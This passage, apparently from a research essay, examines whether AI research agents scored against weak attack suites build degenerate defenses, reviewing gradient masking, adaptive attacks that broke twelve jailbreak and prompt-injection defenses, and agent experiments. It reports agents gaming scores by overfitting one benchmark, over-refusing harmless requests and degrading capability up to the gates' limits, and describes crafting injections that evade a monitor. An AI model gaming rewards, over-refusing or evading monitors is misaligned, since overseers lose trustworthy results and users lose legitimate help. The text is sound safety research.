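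| Added to adversarial training | Designers' attack | Stronger attack | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% | 47% |
| *k*-Winners-Take-All | 50% | 0.2% | over 40% |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | over 40% |

A reward based on the designers' attacks would probably have favored each combination over adversarial training alone, even though each combination was easier to fool. An agent could therefore add a masking step to a robust model and raise its score while making the model easier to fool.

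**Randomness.** The paper that proposed random resizing and padding considered an attack over all the random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation made that attack practical, and accuracy fell from 33% to zero. Mixup Inference, from the 2020 set, blends each picture with randomly chosen others and averages the results. The Mixup Inference paper tested the defense by running several separate attacks and averaging the altered pictures, which doesn't help much when the individual attacks fail. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the blends at every step of one attack. Accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% the same model reached without the defense.

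Detectors of adversarial examples often learned to recognize the attacks their designers had tried. One detector from 2017 caught 99% of the examples from two simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner retrained it on examples from a stronger attack that was not designed to avoid detection, and their best version caught 81% while rejecting 28% of ordinary pictures.

Another method detected adversarial examples of handwritten digits by an unusual statistical pattern. Carlini and Wagner traced the pattern to the borders of the images, where pixels are almost always zero in the original dataset and standard attacks make them slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. This is suite-specific filtering in an image classifier, and the designers had apparently not noticed it.

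In the 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues also broke The Odds are Odd, a more sophisticated detector that adds noise to a picture and checks whether the class scores shift unusually. Its designers reported that it caught 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary picture from another class and altered the input until its scores matched that picture's, both with and without noise. The classifier got all of these inputs wrong, and the detector caught none.

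**Incomplete attacks.** Sometimes the designers' attack needed only better settings. One defense trained several networks to disagree with each other in their less likely answers, and its designers reported 48% accuracy under an attack of ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues started from the designers' own code:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
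| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on what remained | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

The designers had used many attacks, but several were close variants of PGD and failed for the same reason. A suite can therefore look varied even when many of its attacks share the same weakness.

### How far the base rate goes

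Seven of nine is 78%. If the nine defenses from 2018 were a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 40% to 97%. But they were nearly all the defenses at one conference, so the interval matters only for predictions about other defenses. It is probably too narrow for that, because the nine were not independent. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use almost the same idea, and the two defenses that held up are both forms of adversarial training.

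The denominator is also debatable, because an agent that can choose any method could choose one with a proof of robustness. If the three defenses that Athalye and colleagues left out are included, and none of them is counted as a failure, the failure rate is seven of twelve, or 58%.

Both percentages describe published defenses, which are not typical of the ideas people try. Suppose researchers try 100 ideas. Ten raise robust accuracy to 45%, five only mask gradients but score 80%, and the rest do nothing. A conference that accepts the ten highest-scoring defenses would take all five masked ones, so masking would account for 5% of the ideas and 50% of the papers. An agent that keeps only its best result selects even more strongly, and in this example it would always keep a masked defense. The published rate is therefore closer to how often a hill-climbing agent would end up with a masked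 defense than the rate among all attempts, which is unknown.

The other two studies can't simply be added to the total. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses for variety and skipped any that they expected to fail in the same situations as one already on their list, which made the set less representative. All thirteen failed, but concluding with 95% confidence that the true share is above 75% would require a random sample. Carlini and Wagner chose papers by a neutral rule, but it covered only detectors. Pooling all the results would give 30 failures out of 32, a more precise figure than the selection justifies.

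The defenses counted as failures also lost very different amounts of measured robustness. One of the thirteen uses adversarially trained detectors, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to hold. Their attack lowered the robust accuracy of one version from 55% to 37%, so about two-thirds of the measured robustness was real, compared with almost none for *k*-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training. Both count as broken, but a reward of one minus the worst ASR would have been inflated much less for the detector defense.

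Carlini co-authored all three studies, which came from a small group of specialists who were unusually good at finding attacks. Their successes are informative because a working adversarial example is easy to check, but we can infer less from them about how many of these failures an ordinary evaluator would have caught.

### Language-model defenses in 2025

Researchers found the same pattern when they moved from images to text. Nasr and colleagues, again including Carlini, tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

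| Type | Defense | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added prompt text | Spotlighting | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | over 80% |
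| | MELON | 95% |

The rates come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. The Data Sentinel figure is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about the same as without a defense.

The two defenses in the last group depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. MELON runs an assistant a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions again. An automated search with no information about the defense succeeded against MELON 76% of the time. When given a full description of MELON, the search produced injections that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

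PIGuard did best. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, the search succeeded in 71% of cases with PIGuard and in 100% without any defense. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%, so a reasonable utility gate would reject it regardless of how many attacks it stopped.

Results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show a different problem with stored attacks. The benchmark's standard injection never worked on this model, even with no defense, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. An agent rewarded for blocking that injection would earn the maximum reward for doing nothing. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate to 47%, which may be a real improvement, but testing with the stored attack would have shown no change. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

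They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked defended assistants for $20,000 in prizes. The competition and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and usually a defense. The search found a working attack in 69% of them within 800 queries, and the participants collectively found one in all of them. This comparison favors the humans, since many people worked on each scenario while the search ran only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. An automated attack of this kind is thus about as effective as one capable person, and a defense that withstands it may still fail when many people attack it.

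Individual attempts can fail often even when the crowd as a whole has a success rate of 100%. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of the participants' submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. That reduction would help a company that can lock out an attacker after a few tries, but it would do little against someone with unlimited attempts.

### Defenses that have held up

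Adversarial training has the best record of any method in these studies. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to larger models and doesn't carry over from one threat model to another. For example, a network trained to withstand small changes to every pixel may have little protection against large changes to a few.

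Training on attacks did not give language models the same protection. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to how designers produce the training attacks. Successful adversarial training computes new attacks against the current model throughout training. A model trained on precomputed or weak attacks learns to resist those and little else. The comparison draws on work with images, so it offers an explanation for the three failures in their table but does not test that explanation.

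Another group of defenses avoids the problem by limiting what untrusted text can influence. CaMeL, for example, has the assistant plan its actions before it reads any outside material, so an injected instruction cannot add a step to the plan. Such limits make an assistant less useful, since it often needs to read a message before it can decide what to do. Nasr and colleagues left these defenses out because their attacks would have been guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The failure rate therefore applies to defenses without structural guarantees, much as the 2018 study omitted defenses with proofs.

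### From authors to agents

Publication rewarded human researchers for reporting high robust accuracy, much as a score rewards an agent, but the researchers also chose the attacks they tested against. "Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense" tested its defense with a single gradient step, which is a poor test of a randomized network. A developer who sets the attack suite for an agent can require hundreds of steps, repeated attempts and averaging over random draws. Many of the defenses that failed in 2018 and 2020 would then get no reward. This is the best reason to expect agents to do better than human researchers did.

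A stronger suite can still miss new failures. Tramèr and colleagues offer an informal "no-free-lunch" rule that for any proposed attack, it is possible to build a non-robust defense that stops it. The rule doesn't cover how hard such a defense is to find. A human team might try a few dozen variants before a deadline, while an agent can try thousands and see the score after each one. The agent is therefore more likely to find such a defense, even if such defenses are rare.

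The human record gives little reason to rely on agents to avoid masking gradients just because they have read these papers. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, yet all thirteen defenses they examined still failed. The designers of *k*-Winners-Take-All set out to invalidate the gradient after the 2018 study had explained why this doesn't work. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged that language-model defenses were being tested less well than image defenses had been a decade earlier. Knowing the literature could even make the problem worse when the attack suite is fixed, because a paper that explains how masking defeats PGD also shows an agent how to raise its score.

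Researchers had a reason to care whether their defenses worked outside the published evaluation, because their names were on the papers and other people could attack the code. An agent that receives its whole reward when the attack suite finishes running has no comparable reason to care what happens afterward, unless its earlier training gave it one.

Judging by this record, an agent that optimizes against a weak attack suite will probably produce a degenerate defense if nobody attacks the result. The record is not precise enough to tell whether this would happen 60% or 95% of the time, and it provides no rate for strong suites because few of the human designers faced one.

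## Training experiments in which optimization alone produced masking

Human researchers are influenced by deadlines, fashion and the wish to publish as well as by scores, and these influences are hard to separate in the record of their work. Adversarial training removes the other influences, because an optimizer adjusts a network's weights only to lower the loss on images that an attack has just altered. Training against a weak attack has repeatedly produced gradient masking that nobody designed, while the same kind of optimizer, used with a strong attack, has produced networks whose robustness largely held up later.

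### One step in place of the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. A network that makes the inner maximum small is robust by definition, because no allowed change gives a high loss. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses whatever a real attack finds. With the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of full size, the problem becomes

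$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)\Big]$$

The weights θ now determine both the loss on the attacked picture and, through the gradient, the attacked picture itself. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a flexible enough network can therefore reach a loss near zero in two different ways. It can be robust, or it can have a loss surface on which FGSM takes a bad step, so that the loss at the attacked picture is far below the true maximum. They called the second solution a degenerate minimum and compared it to reward hacking. The FGSM loss is the worst-case loss minus the attack's shortfall, so it splits into robustness and gap in the same way as the research agent's reward.

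Nothing in the training algorithm is designed to produce the gap. Each update holds the attacked image fixed and lowers the loss on it, without calculating how the new weights will affect the next attack.

### Attacks that improved accuracy

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and replaced half of each training batch with FGSM examples. The network's accuracy was 76.6% on unaltered photographs and rose to 88.7% when FGSM changed each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255.

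Kurakin and his co-authors named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate its step, and the step is so predictable that the network can apparently learn to infer the label from it. They found the same effect in the digit classifier from the original FGSM paper, which had leaked only 79 labels in 10,000, too few to notice among the attack's successes.

Their remedy was a one-step attack that ignores the correct label and pushes the picture toward the class the network considers least likely. Accuracy under attack then stayed a little below ordinary accuracy, as one would expect. But the network was hardly more robust:

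| Attack, up to 16 levels per pixel | Ordinary training | Training on the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step toward the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| The same attack in many small steps | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Leaked labels can't be the whole explanation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), which introduced one of the two defenses that held up in the 2018 study, reports the same rise in accuracy when the attack doesn't use the correct label. For some step sizes, the FGSM step slightly lowered the loss it was supposed to raise.

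### A gradient worse than a random direction

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues looked for the degenerate minimum in the network that Kurakin's team had trained on the one-step attack. They designed a new attack that spends half of its budget on a random move and only then takes its gradient step. These are the error rates:

| Attack, up to 16 levels per pixel | Ordinary training | Training on the one-step attack |
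|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random move, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The most damaging attack on the ordinary network took two gradient steps. On the adversarially trained network, replacing the first gradient step with a random one made the attack stronger, so the gradient at the original image was less useful to the attack than a random direction. The gradient was larger on average in this network than in the ordinary one (0.17 against 0.10), so it had not vanished.

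Training had changed the network so that the one-step attack produced pictures that were easier to classify. Examples computed on this network gave an undefended network of a different design an error rate of 31%, compared with 39% for examples computed on an ordinary network. If the trained network had only memorized what FGSM-style pictures look like, its examples would not have been weaker against other networks.

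Training on the new random-move attack did not prevent masking. On handwritten digits, a network trained this way got more than 90% right under that attack but 18% under 20-step PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) repeated this training with ten random seeds. Robust accuracy averaged 35% with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, so the same code produced fairly robust networks on some runs and networks with little or no robustness on others.

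*Ensemble Adversarial Training* addressed the problem by mixing in adversarial examples computed on other, fixed networks, so the network being trained could not influence the examples' strength. The highest error rate under attacks transferred from networks outside the training mix fell from 41% to 34%, and the masking became milder. White-box attacks that took several steps or began with a random step still worked about as well as before.

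### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training often works for a while and then fails within one pass through the data (an epoch). Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded it in detail on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels. In their run it happened around epoch 23:

| | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
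|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point η within the allowed range:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

FGSM computes the slope of the loss at the original picture and treats it as constant up to the limit. At an alignment of 1 this is correct, and a single step finds the worst change. At 0.05 the slope at the picture is almost unrelated to the slope nearby. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at the original picture, climbs to 3.0 after 4 levels of change in the direction of the gradient, and falls back to 0.1 at the limit of 8 levels. FGSM moves the full 8 levels and measures a loss of 0.1, while PGD in steps of 2 levels reaches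 the peak on its second step. Wong and colleagues saw signs of this shape in collapsed networks, where PGD's changes tended to end up between zero and the limit instead of at the limit.

One suspected reason that FGSM training fails is that its examples are too uniform, because FGSM moves every pixel by the full amount or not at all. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD and pushing every pixel's change to the limit, which made the examples as uniform as FGSM's. The networks kept 50.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.5% after normal PGD training and 0.0% after FGSM training. PGD training therefore worked because the attack searched for a harmful combination of changes over several steps, not because its examples were more varied.

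Even a very small network can distort its loss surface this way. The collapse also occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that amplifies faint noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

A utility gate would not have caught the collapse. These are results from Wong and colleagues on CIFAR-10, again with a limit of 8 levels:

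| Attack used in training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10 levels | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16 levels | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The two collapsed networks have the best ordinary accuracy in the table.

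Wong and colleagues concluded from the result in the third row that defenders don't need strong attacks during training. They had good evidence for small networks on handwritten digits, where an exact verification method confirmed that random-start FGSM training gave as much robustness as PGD training (96.8% against 96.7% for small changes). But Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked only for changes of up to 6 levels. The random start extended this to 9 levels, but robust accuracy was zero at 10. The random start helped mainly by making the average change smaller, and plain FGSM training with a step of 7 levels did equally well.

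Training collapses more reliably when the attack is weak for the size of change it has to cover. At 8 levels, plain FGSM training ended at 0.0% in all five of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs. They saw no collapse on ImageNet at 2 and 4 levels. Training with two-step PGD, a stronger attack, also collapsed on CIFAR-10, but only at larger limits. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows the same failure with a one-step attack other than FGSM. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that one-step training at 16 levels on ImageNet caused severe label leaking and masking, and that taking two steps avoided both.

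Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost nearly all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern. This is close to the original account of label leaking, with the change FGSM makes to the input as the trigger. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the network's weights that does not show up in the training loss.

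### The same training with a strong attack

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD, using seven steps of 2 pixel levels from a random starting point. The network classified 87.3% of images correctly without an attack, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step version. Accuracy fell as the attacks got stronger but did not collapse, which is the healthy pattern. It was about 4 percentage points higher under the training attack than under the 20-step one, compared with a gap of 87 points for the FGSM-trained network.

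Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in this defense. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) then introduced AutoAttack, which combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with two other attacks. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the AutoAttack results showed that PGD training was still the best defense of its kind, that only methods using extra unlabeled data improved on it, and that the robustness of other defenses said to beat it had been overestimated.

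Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison is unusually clean because they kept the network, data and optimizer the same and changed only the attack. The one-step attack gave 0% and the ten-step attack gave 50%.

Training against a strong attack doesn't guarantee robustness, however. Kurakin and colleagues also tried multi-step attacks in their ImageNet training and got no benefit, perhaps because the network was too small. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every picture the same label. A strong attack prevents masking, but if the network can't become robust, training may produce a classifier that ignores its input, much like a language model that refuses every request.

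### Searches over network designs

Automated architecture search is closer to what a research agent does, since a program proposes network designs, scores them under attack and keeps the best. Two relevant studies show how a search comes to use a weak attack for scoring, though neither documents a search that selected a masked network.

*Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* (2020) uses a "supernet", one large network that contains all the candidate designs, to score each candidate without training it separately. FGSM was usable for this scoring only when the supernet's weights had not been trained on it. When the researchers trained the supernet on FGSM examples, its scores no longer correlated with the proper evaluation. They instead trained it on seven-step PGD and used FGSM only for scoring, and most of the designs that scored well under FGSM also did well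 under PGD.

*Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) includes PGD in its attack suite but leaves out another well-known strong attack, because it takes too much computation and nearly every design would score zero. This is sensible for a search, which can't make progress if almost all designs get the same score. It also means that someone who sets up a reward may weaken the attack suite for practical reasons, especially on hard problems.

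### Language models trained on stored attacks

Defense training for language models often replaces the inner maximization with a fixed set of stored attacks. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) examined how this affects agents that use tools over several steps. They compared undefended models with versions trained by StruQ or by SecAlign, which teaches a model to prefer safe responses over unsafe ones.

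Their test set had 289 attacks written to avoid the usual trigger words, for example by encoding the request or presenting it as research for a novel. It also had 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation with phrases like "bypass certificate validation". For Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the results were:

| Training | Attacks refused | Harmless texts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.7% | 0.0% |
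| StruQ | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| SecAlign | 26.7% | 24.6% |

Li and Zhao report that attacks in two of their three categories bypass these defenses 73–86% of the time on this model, compared with 14–22% for the undefended version.

The bypass figures may overstate how often attacks succeeded, because "bypass" only means that the model did not refuse. StruQ and SecAlign are meant to make a model ignore planted instructions and carry on with the user's task, which would also count as a bypass. The StruQ version gave malformed output at the first step of 69% of ordinary agent tasks, so some of its non-refusals may be malformed too. Its overall bypass rate, 63%, is lower than its rate in each of the three categories (68%, 78% and 86%), which is impossible if the figures cover the same attacks. On a second model, Mistral-7B, StruQ slightly increased the share of attacks refused. The adaptive attacks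 of 2025, which succeeded every time against StruQ, are much better evidence that it can be broken.

The false refusal rates of 25–71% across the two models are more convincing evidence of surface shortcuts, but Li and Zhao tested only 61 texts and did not test the same texts without the security terms. SecAlign's damage extended well beyond texts with trigger words. With SecAlign, Llama refused 47% of ordinary agent tasks at the first step, before it had read any outside text, and the share of tasks Mistral completed fell from 51% to 1%.

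Meta's version of SecAlign avoided these problems, with 0.2% false refusals and almost no loss in completed tasks. The 0.2% must come from a set larger than 61 texts, since one false refusal in 61 would already be 1.6%. This version let through 53% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 3% of prompts that tried to remove the model's restrictions. Li and Zhao attribute this difference to keyword matching, which is plausible, but they give no figures for the undefended model on those two categories.

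### From weights to written methods

Selection by a weak attack is enough to produce masking in image classifiers, without intent, knowledge of the literature or code written for the purpose. But the five collapses in five runs are not an estimate of how often research agents will build degenerate defenses, because agents work differently from gradient descent. Gradient descent makes thousands of tiny changes, each of which only has to lower the loss slightly. An agent makes larger changes that it can describe in words, and its choices depend on what it has read and what its training has taught it to value. It might also recognize an implausible jump in accuracy and investigate.

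But agents that build defenses usually train networks too, so the two kinds of selection can combine. Suppose an agent tries FGSM training because it takes little compute, saves a copy of the network after every epoch, and submits the copy with the highest score. If the score is accuracy under FGSM, the copy from before the collapse has 0.435 and the one from after it has 0.867. The agent therefore submits a network with no robustness to PGD, even though it chose a published method and followed it correctly. If the score is accuracy under PGD, it submits the earlier copy.

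## Experiments with research agents that climb safety benchmarks

Chen and colleagues have come closest to directly testing whether research agents build degenerate defenses. Their agents' best defenses failed on other benchmarks when the score came from a single benchmark, but when it came from three to five, the best methods still beat the untrained models on tests the agents had never seen. None of the attacks used the submitted model's gradient, so the experiments tested for overfitting to a suite but not for gradient masking.

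### The setup

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Two involve attacks, namely jailbreaks, with Phi-4-mini as the target model, and prompt injection, with Qwen3.5-2B. The others include deception, hallucination and sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong). For each kind of misbehavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared a leaderboard and a forum where they could read each other's results and code. Each method they tried got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

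On each benchmark, the score measured how much of the distance between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the new model had covered:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b)=\frac{\mathrm{score}_b-\mathrm{baseline}_b}{1-\mathrm{baseline}_b}$$

Chen and colleagues call this distance the *headroom*. A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.90 closes 75% of it, and a model that gets worse closes a negative percentage. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these percentages across all the benchmarks for a failure. For results of 80%, 80% and 10%, the ordinary average is 57% and the geometric mean is 40%. If any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the score is zero. The agents used the score to guide their search, and it did not change their weights.

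The design included several safeguards against gaming. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks and the target model's baseline scores, but they never saw the test items. For each failure, one more benchmark stayed hidden from the agents throughout. Before any training, another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent also had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and a monitor compared the paper with the code. A utility gate tested general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in one of these areas.

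### Scored on one benchmark

In a side experiment, a team working on prompt injection was scored on a single benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection. Its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom there, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two unscored prompt-injection benchmarks. The model had become somewhat easier to attack on the first of these and had barely changed on the second. If all three benchmarks had counted, the method's geometric mean score would have been zero.

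This is a degenerate defense, and existing benchmarks were enough to expose it. Hiding the test items prevents memorization, but it did not prevent this defense, because the items in one benchmark share a format and a style of attack that an agent can fit from the scores alone.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents were each scored on a different benchmark of harmful requests. Together the teams proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453, of which 405 passed the gates. Every team raised its own score, and the median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then ran each team's winning model on three tests that had not counted toward its score. For all three teams, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of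 zero, where 1 is a perfect score. Scores rose on one of the three tests and fell on the other two.

All four teams, counting the one on prompt injection, therefore ended up with a defense that worked only on the benchmark that scored it. Four teams are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, four out of four would be compatible with a true rate as low as 47%. They were also far from independent, because they all used the same agent model and the same basic design.

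### Scored on three to five benchmarks

In the main runs, the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. The jailbreak suite combined HarmBench with two sets of stored prompts from JailbreakBench, so the harmful requests had an adversarial suffix, were placed in a role-play, or were rewritten. The prompt-injection suite added two sets of attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game about prompt injection. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports winning scores of 67% of the headroom for jailbreaks, 79% for prompt injection, and between 26% and 96% for the other eight failures.

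For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks. If these methods had no effect outside the suite, each comparison would be a coin toss, and ten wins out of ten would happen about once in a thousand tries. The gains also carried over when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Another test used Petri, an automated audit in which one language model invents a scenario and tries to draw out bad behavior. A judge then rates the worst moment of the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Models trained with the agents' methods did better than untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit, so the audit results for those methods are less biased by selection than the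 benchmark results.

The comparison with the single-benchmark teams is good evidence that a varied suite reduces overfitting. The jailbreak comparison is fairly close because both setups used the same target model and the same agent model, although the single-benchmark teams had eight agents instead of five. But the experiments can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of the geometric mean, which gives no credit to a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved. With an ordinary average, an agent could still have earned most of its score by fitting the easiest benchmarks.

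Higher scores did not always mean safer models. For two failures, Chen and colleagues took methods from different places on the leaderboard and ran 100 audits on each. They considered only methods that had passed the capability gate with a score above zero.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception, audit score (lower is safer) | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
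| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The median method improved the audit score nearly as much as the winner did. On prompt injection, the median method lowered the score by 6.2 points and the winner lowered it by 6.6. On deception, the winner did no better than the median method. One explanation is that the methods had already learned all they could from the suite, so further gains on it mostly didn't carry over to the audit. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the small models may have reached their limit within 30 minutes of training, or that returns were steady on a logarithmic scale and only look flat. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right.

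The lowest-ranked deception method improved slightly on every benchmark in its suite, but the audit rated it worse than the untrained model. Using a varied suite and a geometric mean did not prevent a method that made the model worse from getting a positive score.

The agents' best methods also outscored the ideas of 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents could revise theirs more than a hundred times. The comparison therefore mostly measures how much it helps to revise repeatedly against the score, and agents also find gaps in an attack suite this way.

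### Refusal as a way to score

The single-benchmark jailbreak teams found that a model scores better if it refuses more. The table compares the headroom closed by methods that passed the over-refusal gate and by methods that it rejected:

| Scored benchmark | Rejected for over-refusal | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 80.1% | 28.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.2% | 43.1% |

The gate required methods to comply with at least 58% of harmless requests, and the rejected methods complied with as few as 6%. Without the gate, these methods would have been at the top of the leaderboard.

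Two larger runs gave a similar result. In each, twelve agents spent a week on a much bigger model, GLM-4-32B or Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Each submission received a single score based on 548 Petri audit conversations covering ten kinds of harm. The score was the share of the ten that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of the headroom closed on those. A score of 20 could therefore mean that a submission closed about a fifth of the headroom on all ten.

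| | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Rejected by any gate | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected at least partly for over-refusal | 69 | 84 |
| Best accepted score | 21.61 | 38.66 |
| Best rejected score | 48.02 | 54.42 |

On the 32B model, the best rejected submission beat the best accepted one on nine of the ten kinds of harm. On self-harm, for example, it closed 57.8% of the headroom, compared with 13.3% for the accepted one. The rejected submission's average over-refusal rating was 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, above the limit of 1.024. An average of 1.87 could mean that the model refused an entirely harmless request in about one conversation in ten and behaved perfectly in the rest. On the 72B model, the four highest-scoring submissions had also lost some of their ability to do arithmetic.

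These runs used the audit as the score, so it could no longer serve as an independent test. The same is true of a third run, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of the stronger Opus 4.8. That run closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score in about 60 hours, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

The winning submissions tended to degrade the model as much as the gates allowed. A submission failed the over-refusal gate only if the entire confidence interval for its rating was above the limit. The lower end of the interval was exactly at the limit for the 32B winner and 0.001 below it for the 72B winner. In the main runs, the utility gate used 200 to 300 questions per test and missed any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell for the reported method on all ten failures, and on five of them, including jailbreaks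 and prompt injection, it fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points. Some of this loss is probably a normal effect of safety training, but an agent that keeps the highest score among hundreds of methods has no reason to keep losses below what the gates allow.

Short questions can also miss damage that only appears in longer tasks. The defense-trained models that Li and Zhao studied looked good in single-turn tests but failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless agent tasks, compared with 3% for undefended models. The three tests in Chen and colleagues' utility gate don't involve tools, so they would not have measured this. The hidden prompt-injection benchmark might not have revealed it either, because it counts how often attacks on a tool-using model succeed, and a model that can no longer use its tools might score very well.

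A defense that refuses nearly everything may still fail to stop attacks if a language model decides what to refuse. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) describes a human-built defense in which one model keeps a record of what the user wants and another judges each action. Before training, this defense had an ASR of 0% on the original attack but completed none of the ordinary tasks. Attacks written to mislead one or both models succeeded against it 12.5% to 37.5% of the time.

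### What the cheating monitor counted

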